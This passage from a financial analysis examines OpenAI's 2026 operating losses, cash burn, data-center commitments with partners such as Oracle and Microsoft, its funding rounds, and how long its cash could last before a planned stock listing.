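| First quarter | 5.7 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 9.3 | $1.22 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 12.3 | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | 2.6 | 13.5 | $1.09 |
| Nine months | 22.4 | 28.0 | 7.1 | 35.1 | $1.25 |

The first quarter's adjusted loss follows from the −122% margin in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Dina gave the adjusted losses for the next two quarters. The share-based pay for the second quarter is the difference between the two losses.

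The third-quarter loss appears as both $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The lower, adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界), which cited the Wall Street Journal's coverage. The higher figure is the fuller measure of cost because paying staff in shares reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

Comparing a loss that includes share-based pay with one that excludes it can make a growing loss appear to shrink. In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) gave the second-quarter loss as $12.3 billion, which includes share-based pay, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*. The loss then grew by $1.2 billion, or by $0.8 billion without share-based pay. But a reader who compared the $12.3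 billion with the $10.9 billion reported in November, which excludes share-based pay, would conclude that the loss had shrunk by $1.4 billion.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. The drop was large partly because the second quarter was unusually bad. Compared with the first quarter, the loss per dollar fell by only 13 cents. Including share-based pay, OpenAI lost $1.57 per dollar of revenue over the first three quarters, almost the same as the $1.60 it lost in 2025.

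OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue can keep falling without the company ever making a profit. In the third quarter, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while its costs excluding share-based pay rose by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. If this ratio continued, the average loss would fall towards 24 cents per dollar but never reach zero. To approach a profit, OpenAI has to add revenue faster than costs, which it has not yet done in any quarter of 2026.

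The fourth quarter will probably not change that. If annualized revenue stays at the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had reached at the end of September, revenue for the quarter will be $12.5 billion. Another $4.1 billion increase in costs would bring the adjusted loss to $12.5 billion as well. The loss for the year would be about $40 billion, while the plan for a small profit before $32 billion of research compute implied a loss of slightly less than $32 billion.

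These results also raise doubts about the small profit. The adjusted loss for the nine months was $28 billion, while three quarters of the planned research budget is $24 billion. Either OpenAI spent more than planned on research compute, or the rest of the business was still losing money. The sharp rise in expected cash burn makes extra spending on compute the more likely explanation, but OpenAI's reported results are not enough to confirm it.

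### What break-even in 2030 would take

OpenAI breaks even on operating profit when

revenue × gross margin = research compute + other costs.

The left side is gross profit. "Other costs" covers researchers' pay, training data, sales, administration and share-based pay. OpenAI's measure without research compute leaves that term out of the right side, which is why it can show a profit years earlier.

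At a 60% margin, gross profit in 2028 would be about $72 billion, well below the $121 billion cost of research compute alone.

Other costs are the least certain number for 2030. Subtracting estimated inference, research compute and Microsoft's share from the $34 billion total leaves about $14 billion of other costs in 2025. The same subtraction for 2026, using OpenAI's planned computing budget, gives roughly $25 billion. For 2030, the table uses assumed other costs of $60 billion if OpenAI meets its April forecast, $70 billion if it meets the higher July target, and $40 billion if its revenue grows only as fast as Apple's did after the iPhone. OpenAI should have reached the cap on its payments to Microsoft by then under the announced terms.

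| 2030, $ billion | April forecast | July target | Apple's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 275 | 350 | 143 |
| Gross profit at a 60% margin | 165 | 210 | 86 |
| Other costs | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Research compute | 100 | 129 | 100 |
| Operating result | +5 | +11 | −54 |
| Gross margin needed to break even | 58% | 57% | 98% |
| Research compute that would give exactly zero | 105 | 140 | 46 |

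The $129 billion for July is also an assumption. It comes from raising research compute by 29%, the percentage by which OpenAI's forecast for all computing rose from February to July.

If revenue meets either target, OpenAI makes a small profit. That result depends heavily on gross margin, because each percentage point is worth $2.75 billion at $275 billion of revenue. At a 52% margin, the bottom of its forecast range, OpenAI would lose $17 billion, and at 67% it would earn $24 billion. Its own assumptions are therefore consistent with a first profit in 2030 or later.

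At Apple's pace, no realistic margin would give OpenAI a profit in 2030 unless it cut research compute spending to about $46 billion, less than half the planned amount. That would still be more than five times what it spent on research compute in 2025.

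## Why the cash burn differs from the loss

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 but burned only about $8 billion in cash. In the first quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion, or $7 billion without share-based pay, and burned $3.7 billion. Most of the difference seems to come from paying staff in shares, using computing credits and paying some bills later.

OpenAI "spent" $8 billion in 2025, $1 billion less than its target, according to a Reuters story carried by The Manila Times, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). Total costs were $34 billion, so "spent" must mean cash burn. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of the year, which leaves about $5.5 billion for the second. The figure for early 2026 comes from documents that OpenAI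 shared with shareholders, according to Dey's *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026).

| Period | Cash burn ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Burn as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 58% |
| Second half of 2025 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 63% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 65% |

These figures leave out money from investors. OpenAI's cash and securities rose from $40 billion to $73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), so investors must have put in about $37 billion that quarter.

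### From the loss to the cash

The table below starts from the operating loss and adds back costs that took no cash. OpenAI has not published such a calculation, so the row for credits and unpaid bills is the remainder after the other rows.

| $ billion | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| Interest and other income | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Share-based pay | about +6 | +2.3 |
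| Buildings and equipment | unknown | −0.05 |
| Credits, unpaid bills, advance payments and other items | about +4.8 | about +3.0 |
| Cash burn | about −8 | −3.7 |

**Interest and other income.** In Zitron's figures for 2025, the operating loss and the revaluation of investors' interests add up to $62.5 billion, but the total net loss was $60.4 billion. Other income must therefore have been about $2.1 billion. The same subtraction with The Decoder's figures gives $0.4 billion for early 2026. The table counts all of this income as cash, which may overstate the cash received.

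**Share-based pay** is well documented and explains almost half of the 2025 gap. It doesn't explain any of the early 2026 gap between the $7 billion loss and the $3.7 billion burn, because the $7 billion figure already excludes it.

A computing credit is a right to use a supplier's computers without paying cash. If Microsoft invests $10 billion in cash and OpenAI spends it on Microsoft's computers, OpenAI burns $10 billion. If Microsoft provides $10 billion of credits instead, OpenAI gets the same computing and records the same cost, but burns no cash. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI used Microsoft credits in 2025 but did not give an amount.

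The newspaper's calculation from the $38.5 billion net loss to about $8 billion, which Zhao Ying (赵颖, 2026) summarized for Wallstreetcn, does not quite add up. The revaluation charge of about $30 billion leaves only $0.5 billion of the difference for other items, but share-based pay alone was about $6 billion. The newspaper's sources may have given it the cash burn under another name.

**Unpaid bills.** OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron. That was about 77 days' worth of Microsoft's $17.2 billion in charges for the year, which is not unusual between large companies. The debt reduced the 2025 cash burn only by the amount it grew during the year. If Microsoft's charges grew in line with OpenAI's total costs and the payment terms stayed the same, OpenAI owed about $1.3 billion a year earlier, so the debt grew by $2.3 billion. That would explain about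 half of the remaining $4.8 billion difference.

**Customers' advance payments** may explain part of the difference, but this is undocumented. A business that pays $1,200 in December for a year of ChatGPT adds $1,200 to OpenAI's cash that month but only $100 to its revenue. SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, and some of that could have been for later services.

If OpenAI bought its own data centers, its cash burn would far exceed its loss, because depreciation would spread their cost over several years in its accounts. It has bought very little so far, spending about $46 million on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Vested Finance's *OpenAI has reportedly taken on $0 debt*.

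Since then, the gap seems to have reversed, with cash burn now larger than the loss. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, including about $41 billion in the last nine months. Its adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters totaled $21 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue reaches $12.5 billion and costs rise by as much as they did in the third quarter, the fourth-quarter loss will be about $12.5 billion, bringing the nine-month total to $33.5 billion. JRJ warned readers in November not to equate the loss with the cash outflow.

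Running out of credits could raise the burn to the level of the adjusted loss, but not above it. To burn $8 billion more than it loses, OpenAI has to pay off old bills, pay suppliers in advance or buy hardware. Hardware fits best because DoNews attributed the higher burn partly to hardware development, but OpenAI has not given a breakdown. Delaying payment reduces the burn only while the bills keep growing, because once they level off, OpenAI pays as much each year as it is billed.

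### Who pays for the data centers

OpenAI's executives estimate that one gigawatt of AI computing costs around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. At that price, the $46 million OpenAI spent on buildings and equipment would pay for less than one megawatt. Other companies build most of OpenAI's data centers and buy the chips, and OpenAI pays them rent.

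The largest cloud contract is with Oracle, for 4.5 gigawatts. An early account, *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, described it as a $30 billion project. That was probably a yearly sum, because 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $225 billion to build. Later reports put the contract at $300 billion, or $60 billion a year for five years. The money moves in three steps:

1. **Building.** Oracle and the developers it works with prepare the sites, and Oracle buys the chips. Suppose that they borrow the whole $225 billion. OpenAI pays nothing yet, so neither its loss nor its cash burn rises.
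2. **Renting.** As the sites open, OpenAI starts to pay, and the rent counts towards both its loss and its burn.
3. **Repaying.** Oracle uses the rent to repay the loans. If it repays them evenly over five years at 6% interest, the interest comes to about $34 billion. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs another $20 billion. Of the $300 billion, about $21 billion is left for staff, maintenance and profit.

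By renting, OpenAI avoids spending $225 billion before it can use the first chip. In this example, renting costs about $55 billion more than buying over five years, excluding electricity, which OpenAI would need either way.

Accounts differ on when the payments begin. Rolfes wrote in *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) that Oracle requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue that OpenAI projected for that year. But the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, who added up OpenAI's deals in November 2025, cited Oracle's chief executive as saying the payments start in fiscal year 2028, which begins in June 2027. Tunguz assumed $25 billion for 2027, because the buildings would open gradually, and the full rate from 2028. His schedule seems more realistic, since Oracle is unlikely to be able to charge for buildings it has not finished.

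If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose first. It could rent the chips to others, but in the example above it needs 93% of the contract price to cover its costs. If the new customers paid only 60%, Oracle would be short by about $99 billion over five years, minus whatever the equipment was worth at the end. Oracle's shareholders would bear that loss. Its lenders would lose money only if Oracle could not pay, or if they had lent to a separate company that owned nothing but the data center. Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips, but it would sell fewer in future.

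Investors seem to share this view of who depends on OpenAI. Global Times (环球时报, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on December 4, 2026, after news that OpenAI's sales had stalled. Shares in Broadcom, Micron, Intel and many energy companies and contractors that help build data centers also fell. Hostile questioning of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing also contributed to the declines.

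### Commitments by partner

The next table uses Tunguz's list from November 2025, with Rolfes's newer figure for Amazon.

| Partner | Size ($ billion) | Years | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | 350 | 2026–2032, estimated | Plan for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips. The companies gave no price. |
| Oracle | 300 | 2027–2032, estimated | Contract with yearly payments |
| Microsoft | 250 | To about 2031, estimated | Commitment to buy cloud services |
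| Amazon | 138 | 2025–2031 for the first 38 | Contract for cloud services, plus a later expansion by 100 |
| Nvidia | 100 | From late 2026 | Announced plan for 10 gigawatts |
| AMD | 90 | From late 2026 | Plan for 6 gigawatts. AMD called the sum potential revenue. |
| CoreWeave | 22 | To 2029 | Three contracts for data-center capacity |

The total is $1.25 trillion. Rolfes gave "over $1.15 trillion", which is Tunguz's older total from before the Amazon expansion.

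The Nvidia entry does not belong in this sum because it is money OpenAI would receive. In 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt of Nvidia equipment went into use. The equipment would cost several times as much, but part of it is probably in data centers that Oracle and others rent to OpenAI, which the list already counts.

The Broadcom figure is based on Tunguz's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's executives said a complete site would cost $50 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the same plan to $500 billion. Tunguz put the margin of error for his yearly figures at 30% to 50%.

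The contracts with the four cloud companies are firmer and add up to $710 billion. This is close to two other published totals for OpenAI's purchase commitments, around $665 billion from Vested Finance and $750 billion through 2030 from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The similar totals suggest that OpenAI's legal commitments are mainly the cloud contracts, and that the chip plans are looser.

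Huxiu called the $665 billion non-cancellable, but the same number appeared in February as OpenAI's forecast of its spending on training and running AI through 2030. A forecast and a sum of signed contracts are unlikely to match to the billion, so later reports may have confused one with the other.

Rolfes argued that OpenAI's obligations are fixed while its revenue is not. He is right about the direction of the risk, but "fixed" is too strong for the Broadcom and AMD plans, and the cancellation terms of the cloud contracts are not public. He also treated it as a bad sign that Altman and Friar had jointly denied a dispute over whether OpenAI could afford its future contracts. That is weak evidence, because executives would deny such a report whether or not it was true.

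The timing is a better reason for concern. In his later note, Rolfes wrote that OpenAI's valuation assumes it will stop burning cash before its infrastructure payments peak. On Tunguz's schedule, the payments jump from $173 billion in 2029 to $295 billion in 2030, the year OpenAI expects positive cash flow. The 2030 payments would equal 84% of the $350 billion revenue target that OpenAI had in July.

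### Where the $1.4 trillion went

The best-known total comes from Altman, who wrote on November 6, 2025, of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (quoted in Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). He did not list the deals included in that total. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1.4 trillion would pay for 28 gigawatts, so he probably based the figure on capacity goals and an average price as well as signed contracts.

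In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much lower figure for compute spending, about $600 billion through 2030, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. The new total covers about five years and the earlier $1.4 trillion covered eight, so the cut for the years through 2030 may have been about a quarter. Under Tunguz's schedule, which puts most of the payments late, OpenAI would spend $644 billion of its $1.15 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Scaling that up to $1.4 trillion gives $784 billion for the same years.

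Even that is uncertain, because the schedule has OpenAI spending only $14 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending commitments for that year at about $50 billion. If the schedule is too low in the early years, the original plan for the period was larger, and so was the cut.

Published totals therefore differ for several reasons:

- They cover different periods, from five years to more than ten.
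- Some include only contracts, while others include announced plans.
- Some count the full price of building a data center, and others only OpenAI's rent.
- A chip deal and a cloud contract can include the same chips.

OpenAI and its partners have also changed some of the deals. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services in the same renegotiation. The end of exclusivity allowed OpenAI to sign its contract with Amazon a few days later. Nvidia put $30 billion into the February funding round instead of the $100 billion it had intended to provide in stages.

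### How compute can rise while cash burn falls

In its July presentation, OpenAI raised its forecast of spending on computing and infrastructure through 2030 to $856 billion, but cut its forecast of cash burn to $278 billion from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan said cash burn could fall while spending rose because partners finance much of the construction.

Suppose, for example, that OpenAI plans to buy one gigawatt of equipment in 2030 for $50 billion. It then decides instead to rent two gigawatts, which a partner builds for $100 billion and makes available from the middle of that year. At the Oracle contract's price of $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, OpenAI pays $13.3 billion in 2030 for half a year's use of the two gigawatts. The planned infrastructure has doubled, but the cash burn through 2030 has fallen by about $37 billion. If the lease runs for five years, OpenAI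 owes about $120 billion more after 2030, outside the forecast period.

It is less clear that this happened at OpenAI. Stan compared July's computing forecast with one from February, but July's cash burn forecast with one from May. The yearly figures in the February forecast add up to a burn of $179 billion through 2030, including the positive cash flow expected in 2030. Between February and July, the computing forecast therefore rose by about $256 billion and the cash burn forecast by about $99 billion.

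That still leaves $157 billion of extra computing spending that did not add to cash burn. Higher expected sales explain part of it. If revenue grows at a steady rate to July's target for 2030, it will total about $85 billion more over the five years than in the February forecast. The remaining $70 billion or so could reflect partners' financing, lower spending elsewhere or a change of definition. As Stan noted, the February total covered only computing, while the July total also covered infrastructure.

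### Suppliers that invest in their customer

Several of the companies that sell computing to OpenAI also own part of it or have promised it money. Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, in the October 2025 restructuring. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* pointed out that Microsoft earns from OpenAI both as a supplier and through its share of revenue. Amazon invested $50 billion in the February round, which OpenAI announced together with a much larger cloud contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

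AMD's deal works in the opposite direction, by letting OpenAI buy shares in its supplier. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. It can buy the last of them only if the share price reaches $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, more than the $90 billion of chips that AMD hoped to sell, so AMD's other shareholders would in effect have paid for OpenAI's chips.

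Critics say that such deals inflate demand. If OpenAI spends Amazon's $50 billion on Amazon's computers, Amazon reports $50 billion in sales paid for with its own money. Its shareholders may mistake these sales for ordinary demand and support the construction of more data centers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, said in October 2025 that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". He thought the commitments were meant to give large companies so much to lose that they need OpenAI to succeed, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*.

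OpenAI answers that the demand is real. A spokesman told the Journal in November 2025 that customers wanted more computing than was available, and Altman wrote that having too little was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. According to Smith, OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for unforeseen demand. Under its original plan, Nvidia would invest only as each gigawatt went into use, but chips can be in use without customers paying enough for what they produce.

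OpenAI's revenue is a better test of the demand. Customers paid it $13.1 billion in 2025, about 80% of the $16.3 billion it spent on cloud services. In 2026, revenue of $36 billion would be a smaller share, about 72% of the $50 billion it had committed to spend on computing. Most of the demand therefore comes from paying customers, though OpenAI also has to pay its staff from this revenue.

The $80 billion from OpenAI's suppliers Amazon and Nvidia equals about 11% of the $710 billion in cloud contracts OpenAI has signed, so customers and other investors have to pay for nearly all the rest. But the same $80 billion would cover OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 almost twice over. The criticism is therefore stronger for the sales that suppliers report now than for the contracts as a whole.

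Suppliers that also invest in OpenAI take a larger risk than those that only sell to it. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose its stake, its share of revenue and one of its largest cloud customers at the same time, so it has a reason to accept later payment or easier terms rather than let OpenAI fail. CBINews, citing the Journal, wrote that the prospects of Nvidia and Oracle depend heavily on whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. Such a supplier can help OpenAI through a bad year, but it has less money to do so if its own shares and sales are falling for the same reason.

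## Paying for the losses until break-even

In early December 2026, a source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Based on OpenAI's published forecasts, that would last until about the end of 2028, a year before the company expects to stop burning cash. To cover the remaining year, OpenAI has to raise more money or spend less.

### The $122 billion round

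Most of the money came from a $122 billion funding round that OpenAI closed on March 31, 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI called the sum "committed capital" because investors had promised all of it but paid only part. Three companies accounted for 90% of the total.

| Investor | Amount ($ billion) | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 50 | 15 in the first quarter, 13.7 in the second, 21.3 in July |
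| SoftBank | 30 | 10 each due on April 1, July 1 and October 1 |
| Nvidia | 30 | – |
| Microsoft, investment funds and individuals | 12 | More than 3 of this from individuals, through banks |

Amazon's contribution had the most complicated terms. The company promised $15 billion at once and another $35 billion later. According to GeekWire, two events could force Amazon to pay the second part: a milestone that the public version of the agreement leaves out, or a stock listing by OpenAI. The obligation would lapse if neither happened by the end of 2028, or if the companies ended their joint development agreement.

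PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported that Amazon had paid everything by July 31, although OpenAI had not listed. Amazon gave no reason. OpenAI's confidential filing in June could not have forced the payment, because Amazon's deadline was at least five business days after a public filing. Reaching the secret milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon bought them in two parts, in different quarters. At least the first of these payments therefore looks voluntary.

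SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, funded its new $30 billion investment in OpenAI with a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. It had already invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI since September 2024, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, so the new investment brought its total to $64.6 billion.

OpenAI has borrowed very little. Banks have agreed to lend it about $4.7 billion whenever it asks, but it had used none of this by the end of March. Its partners borrow instead. In November 2025 the Financial Times counted $96 billion of debt connected with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion of this, and the investment firm Blue Owl and the data-center builder Crusoe had borrowed $28 billion. Oracle and another builder, Vantage,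 were negotiating for the other $38 billion. Oracle then announced plans to raise $50 billion in 2026 through debt and new shares, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026).

### The round of late 2026

In September OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors wanted to buy at that price, so it cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had secured $11 billion. It then gave investors more time to commit, but in December it was still struggling to raise the other $9 billion.

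*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report based on accounts from six people familiar with the fundraising. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The adviser's experience may not be typical, but the lower target and extended deadline also show weak demand.

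The amounts are small for OpenAI. $20 billion would last just over five months at the $45 billion a year it now expects to burn. It would also buy only 1.6% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, whereas investors in the March round got about 14%. That valuation is 47% higher than in March, so investors may be objecting more to the price than to investing in OpenAI at all. A round at March's $852 billion valuation would test this, but OpenAI has not tried one.

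### How long $130 billion lasts

Forlini's source did not break down the $130 billion. A balance sheet lists everything a company owns, including equipment, prepaid computing, shares in other companies and bills customers have not yet paid. If $130 billion were the total of all these, OpenAI would have much less than that to spend.

OpenAI had $73 billion of cash and securities at the end of March. By then, investors had paid in about $37 billion through funding rounds.

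| Item | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Cash and securities at the end of March | 73 |
| Rest of the $122 billion round | +85 |
| First part of the late-2026 round | +11 |
| Cash burn from April to November | −37 |
| Expected at the end of November | 132 |

The cash burn in this table assumes that OpenAI spends evenly over the last nine months of the year. The result is very close to $130 billion, so the source was probably describing cash and securities. It also suggests that OpenAI has received nearly all the promised money. But OpenAI has debts to set against the $130 billion. It owed Microsoft alone $3.64 billion at the end of 2025.

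OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. Its last reported forecast for 2028 is the $85 billion from February, which leaves

130 − 40 − 85 = 5

billion dollars at the end of 2028. December 2026 will probably use up most of that remainder, because OpenAI is burning about $4.6 billion a month. The February forecast for 2028 is old, but the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 together have hardly changed since then, from $82 billion to $85 billion.

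The next table changes one assumption at a time. For cases where the money lasts into 2029, the table uses February's forecast that OpenAI will burn $51 billion in cash that year.

| Assumption | Cash at the end of 2027 ($ billion) | Money runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts as above | 90 | February 2029 |
| OpenAI raises the missing $9 billion | 99 | April 2029 |
| $20 billion of the $130 billion cannot be spent | 70 | October 2028 |
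| Revenue in 2027 is a third below forecast, at a 50% margin | 72 | November 2028 |
| The 2027 burn exceeds its forecast by 80%, as in 2026 | 58 | September 2028 |
| The 2028 burn stays at $40 billion | 90 | December 2029 |
| OpenAI halves research compute from 2028 | 90 | Not before 2031 |

The last row uses the earlier example in which OpenAI spends less on research and loses most of its growth as a result. It would still have $35 billion at the end of 2030. In every other case it would need more money before 2030, though only about $1 billion in the second-to-last row.

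Under the basic forecasts, the shortage reaches $46 billion at the end of 2029. OpenAI's July forecast implies a larger shortage. If the forecast's $278 billion of cash burn covers 2026 to 2030, about $193 billion of it would fall in 2028 to 2030. OpenAI would enter 2028 with $90 billion, so it would need at least another $103 billion.

To avoid a public warning about its survival, OpenAI needs new money, or a credible plan to spend less, by about the beginning of 2028. US accounting rules require a company's management to assess whether it can meet its obligations for a year after it issues its accounts. When OpenAI issues its 2027 accounts in early 2028, that year will end in early 2029, just when its money runs out.

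### Outside estimates of the gap

The bank HSBC published the best-known estimate in November 2025. It expected OpenAI to make no profit by 2030 and to face a funding shortfall of $207 billion, which the company would have to cover through new shares, debt or extra sales. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the method. HSBC's analysts added OpenAI's new cloud contracts to their model and estimated its computing costs at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, including $620 billion in data-center rent. They expected revenue to reach $213 billion in 2030, when 44% of the world's adults would be using OpenAI's products.

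Several of these inputs are now out of date:

- **Funding.** OpenAI has raised $133 billion since the estimate. If HSBC had not already counted any of it, the shortfall drops to $74 billion.
- **Computing.** OpenAI's own forecast of spending on computing and infrastructure through 2030 rose to $856 billion in July, $64 billion more than HSBC assumed.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's July target for 2030 is $350 billion, far above HSBC's figure, but this is a plan and not a result. Revenue has to grow 56% a year from $36 billion in 2026 even to reach $213 billion, so HSBC's assumption may still prove too high.

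The first two changes together give a shortfall of about $138 billion, somewhat above the $46 billion to $103 billion from OpenAI's own forecasts. HSBC's lower revenue forecast could easily account for the difference.

HSBC also calculated that OpenAI could add $194 billion of revenue if the share of users who pay rose from 10% to 20%. That is probably a total over several years, because if 44% of adults means about 2.7 billion users, another 10% of them paying $20 a month would add $65 billion a year. About 8% of users pay now, which is still below HSBC's starting figure of 10%.

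Deutsche Bank estimated that OpenAI's negative cash flow would total $143 billion from 2024 to 2029. This figure excludes any funding, so it is not comparable with the shortfall HSBC estimated. OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 and its latest reported forecasts for 2026 to 2029 add up to about $229 billion. This total is 60% more than Deutsche Bank's estimate, even though it leaves out 2024.

The February forecast put spending through 2030 at $665 billion, much of which revenue would pay for. In June 2026 Rolfes gave this far larger figure as the cash burn.

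Rolfes also asked how much cash OpenAI has to generate in 2030 to justify its valuation. Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year and that cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. If *F* is the free cash flow in 2030 and *n* the number of years until the end of 2030, then

value today = *F* × 1.03 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ 1.10ⁿ.

With *n* = 5, a valuation of $852 billion requires about $93 billion, close to the $95 billion to $105 billion that Rolfes calculated. With *n* = 4, the latest round's valuation of $1.25 trillion requires $124 billion. OpenAI's February forecast for 2030 was $39 billion. The comparison is too harsh, because a company whose sales had just grown by half would be very unlikely to slow to 3% growth the next year. Still, investors who buy in at $1.25 trillion are relying mostly on profits after 2030.

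### The stock listing

OpenAI could close the whole gap by listing its shares. Rolfes assumed that AI companies would sell 5% to 10% of their shares when they listed. On that assumption, OpenAI would raise $63 billion to $125 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $43 billion to $85 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were preparing to list OpenAI in the last quarter of 2026 at a valuation near $1 trillion. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Huxiu. It officially attributed the delay to public concern about the risks of fast AI development, while some investors attributed it to doubts about the price. Those doubts explain the delay better, because OpenAI could not find enough buyers at $1.4 trillion in September, and Anthropic listed in November despite the same public concern. OpenAI does seem to have accepted some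 setbacks for safety. On November 30 it wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September for safety research and had lost ground to competitors as a result.

The listing already affects how OpenAI runs its business. In a memo to staff reported on December 4, Brockman wrote that until the listing, "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the most important measure. This favors work that brings in money soon.

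OpenAI has to publish a version of its confidential June filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. That version will contain audited accounts, a description of the main contracts and a list of risks. Rolfes expected it to leave out the following:

- revenue from consumers, businesses, developers and advertising separately
- the cost of inference per token and of training each model
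- a single total for computing commitments that counts no deal twice
- the terms with Microsoft after 2030
- Altman's shareholding

This list seems too pessimistic. US rules require a listing company to disclose its top executives' pay and shareholdings, so Altman's stake will be public. Anthropic's prospectus also gave more detail about sales than the rules require, including the number of customers who had paid over $1 million in the past year (more than 1,900). Investors will expect similar figures from OpenAI. The cost of each model is the item most likely to stay secret, because competitors would learn a lot from it.

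Anthropic's listing gives investors a market price to compare with OpenAI's valuation. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser, and two other investors thought OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion.

By December 4, however, Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price, giving the company a value of about $2.2 trillion. The next table shows each valuation as a multiple of annualized revenue, using Anthropic's October figure of $81 billion.

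| Valuation | $ billion | Multiple of annualized revenue | OpenAI's value at that multiple ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, latest round | 1,250 | 25 | 1,250 |
| Anthropic, offer price | 1,500 | 19 | 930 |
| Anthropic, December 4 | 2,175 | 27 | 1,340 |

Within a few weeks, the comparison with Anthropic went from undermining OpenAI's price to roughly supporting it. But investors pay a high multiple for growth, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October while OpenAI's stalled, so OpenAI's multiple would normally be lower than Anthropic's. The two companies also count partner sales differently, and Anthropic's multiple would be higher under OpenAI's method.

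Anthropic also took money that might have gone to OpenAI. It raised nearly $120 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, according to Huxiu. An investment fund that wants AI shares no longer has to accept OpenAI's terms, because it can buy Anthropic shares instead and sell them on any trading day.

### If the money runs short

The mildest outcome is a lower valuation. To raise $100 billion, OpenAI would have to give new investors 7% of the company if it was valued at $1.25 trillion before the deal, and 17% if it was valued at $500 billion. Existing shareholders would lose a lot, but the company would get its money. A lower share price could also increase the cash burn. OpenAI paid its staff $7.1 billion in shares in the first nine months of 2026, and employees who expect the shares to fall will ask for more of their pay in cash.

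Investors might refuse to invest in OpenAI at any reasonable price, for example after a general fall in AI shares. OpenAI would then have to cut research. Halving research compute in 2028 would save roughly $60 billion, enough to cover the basic shortage through 2029. But the cut would reduce later sales, so it works best as a way to get through a year or two when nobody wants to invest.

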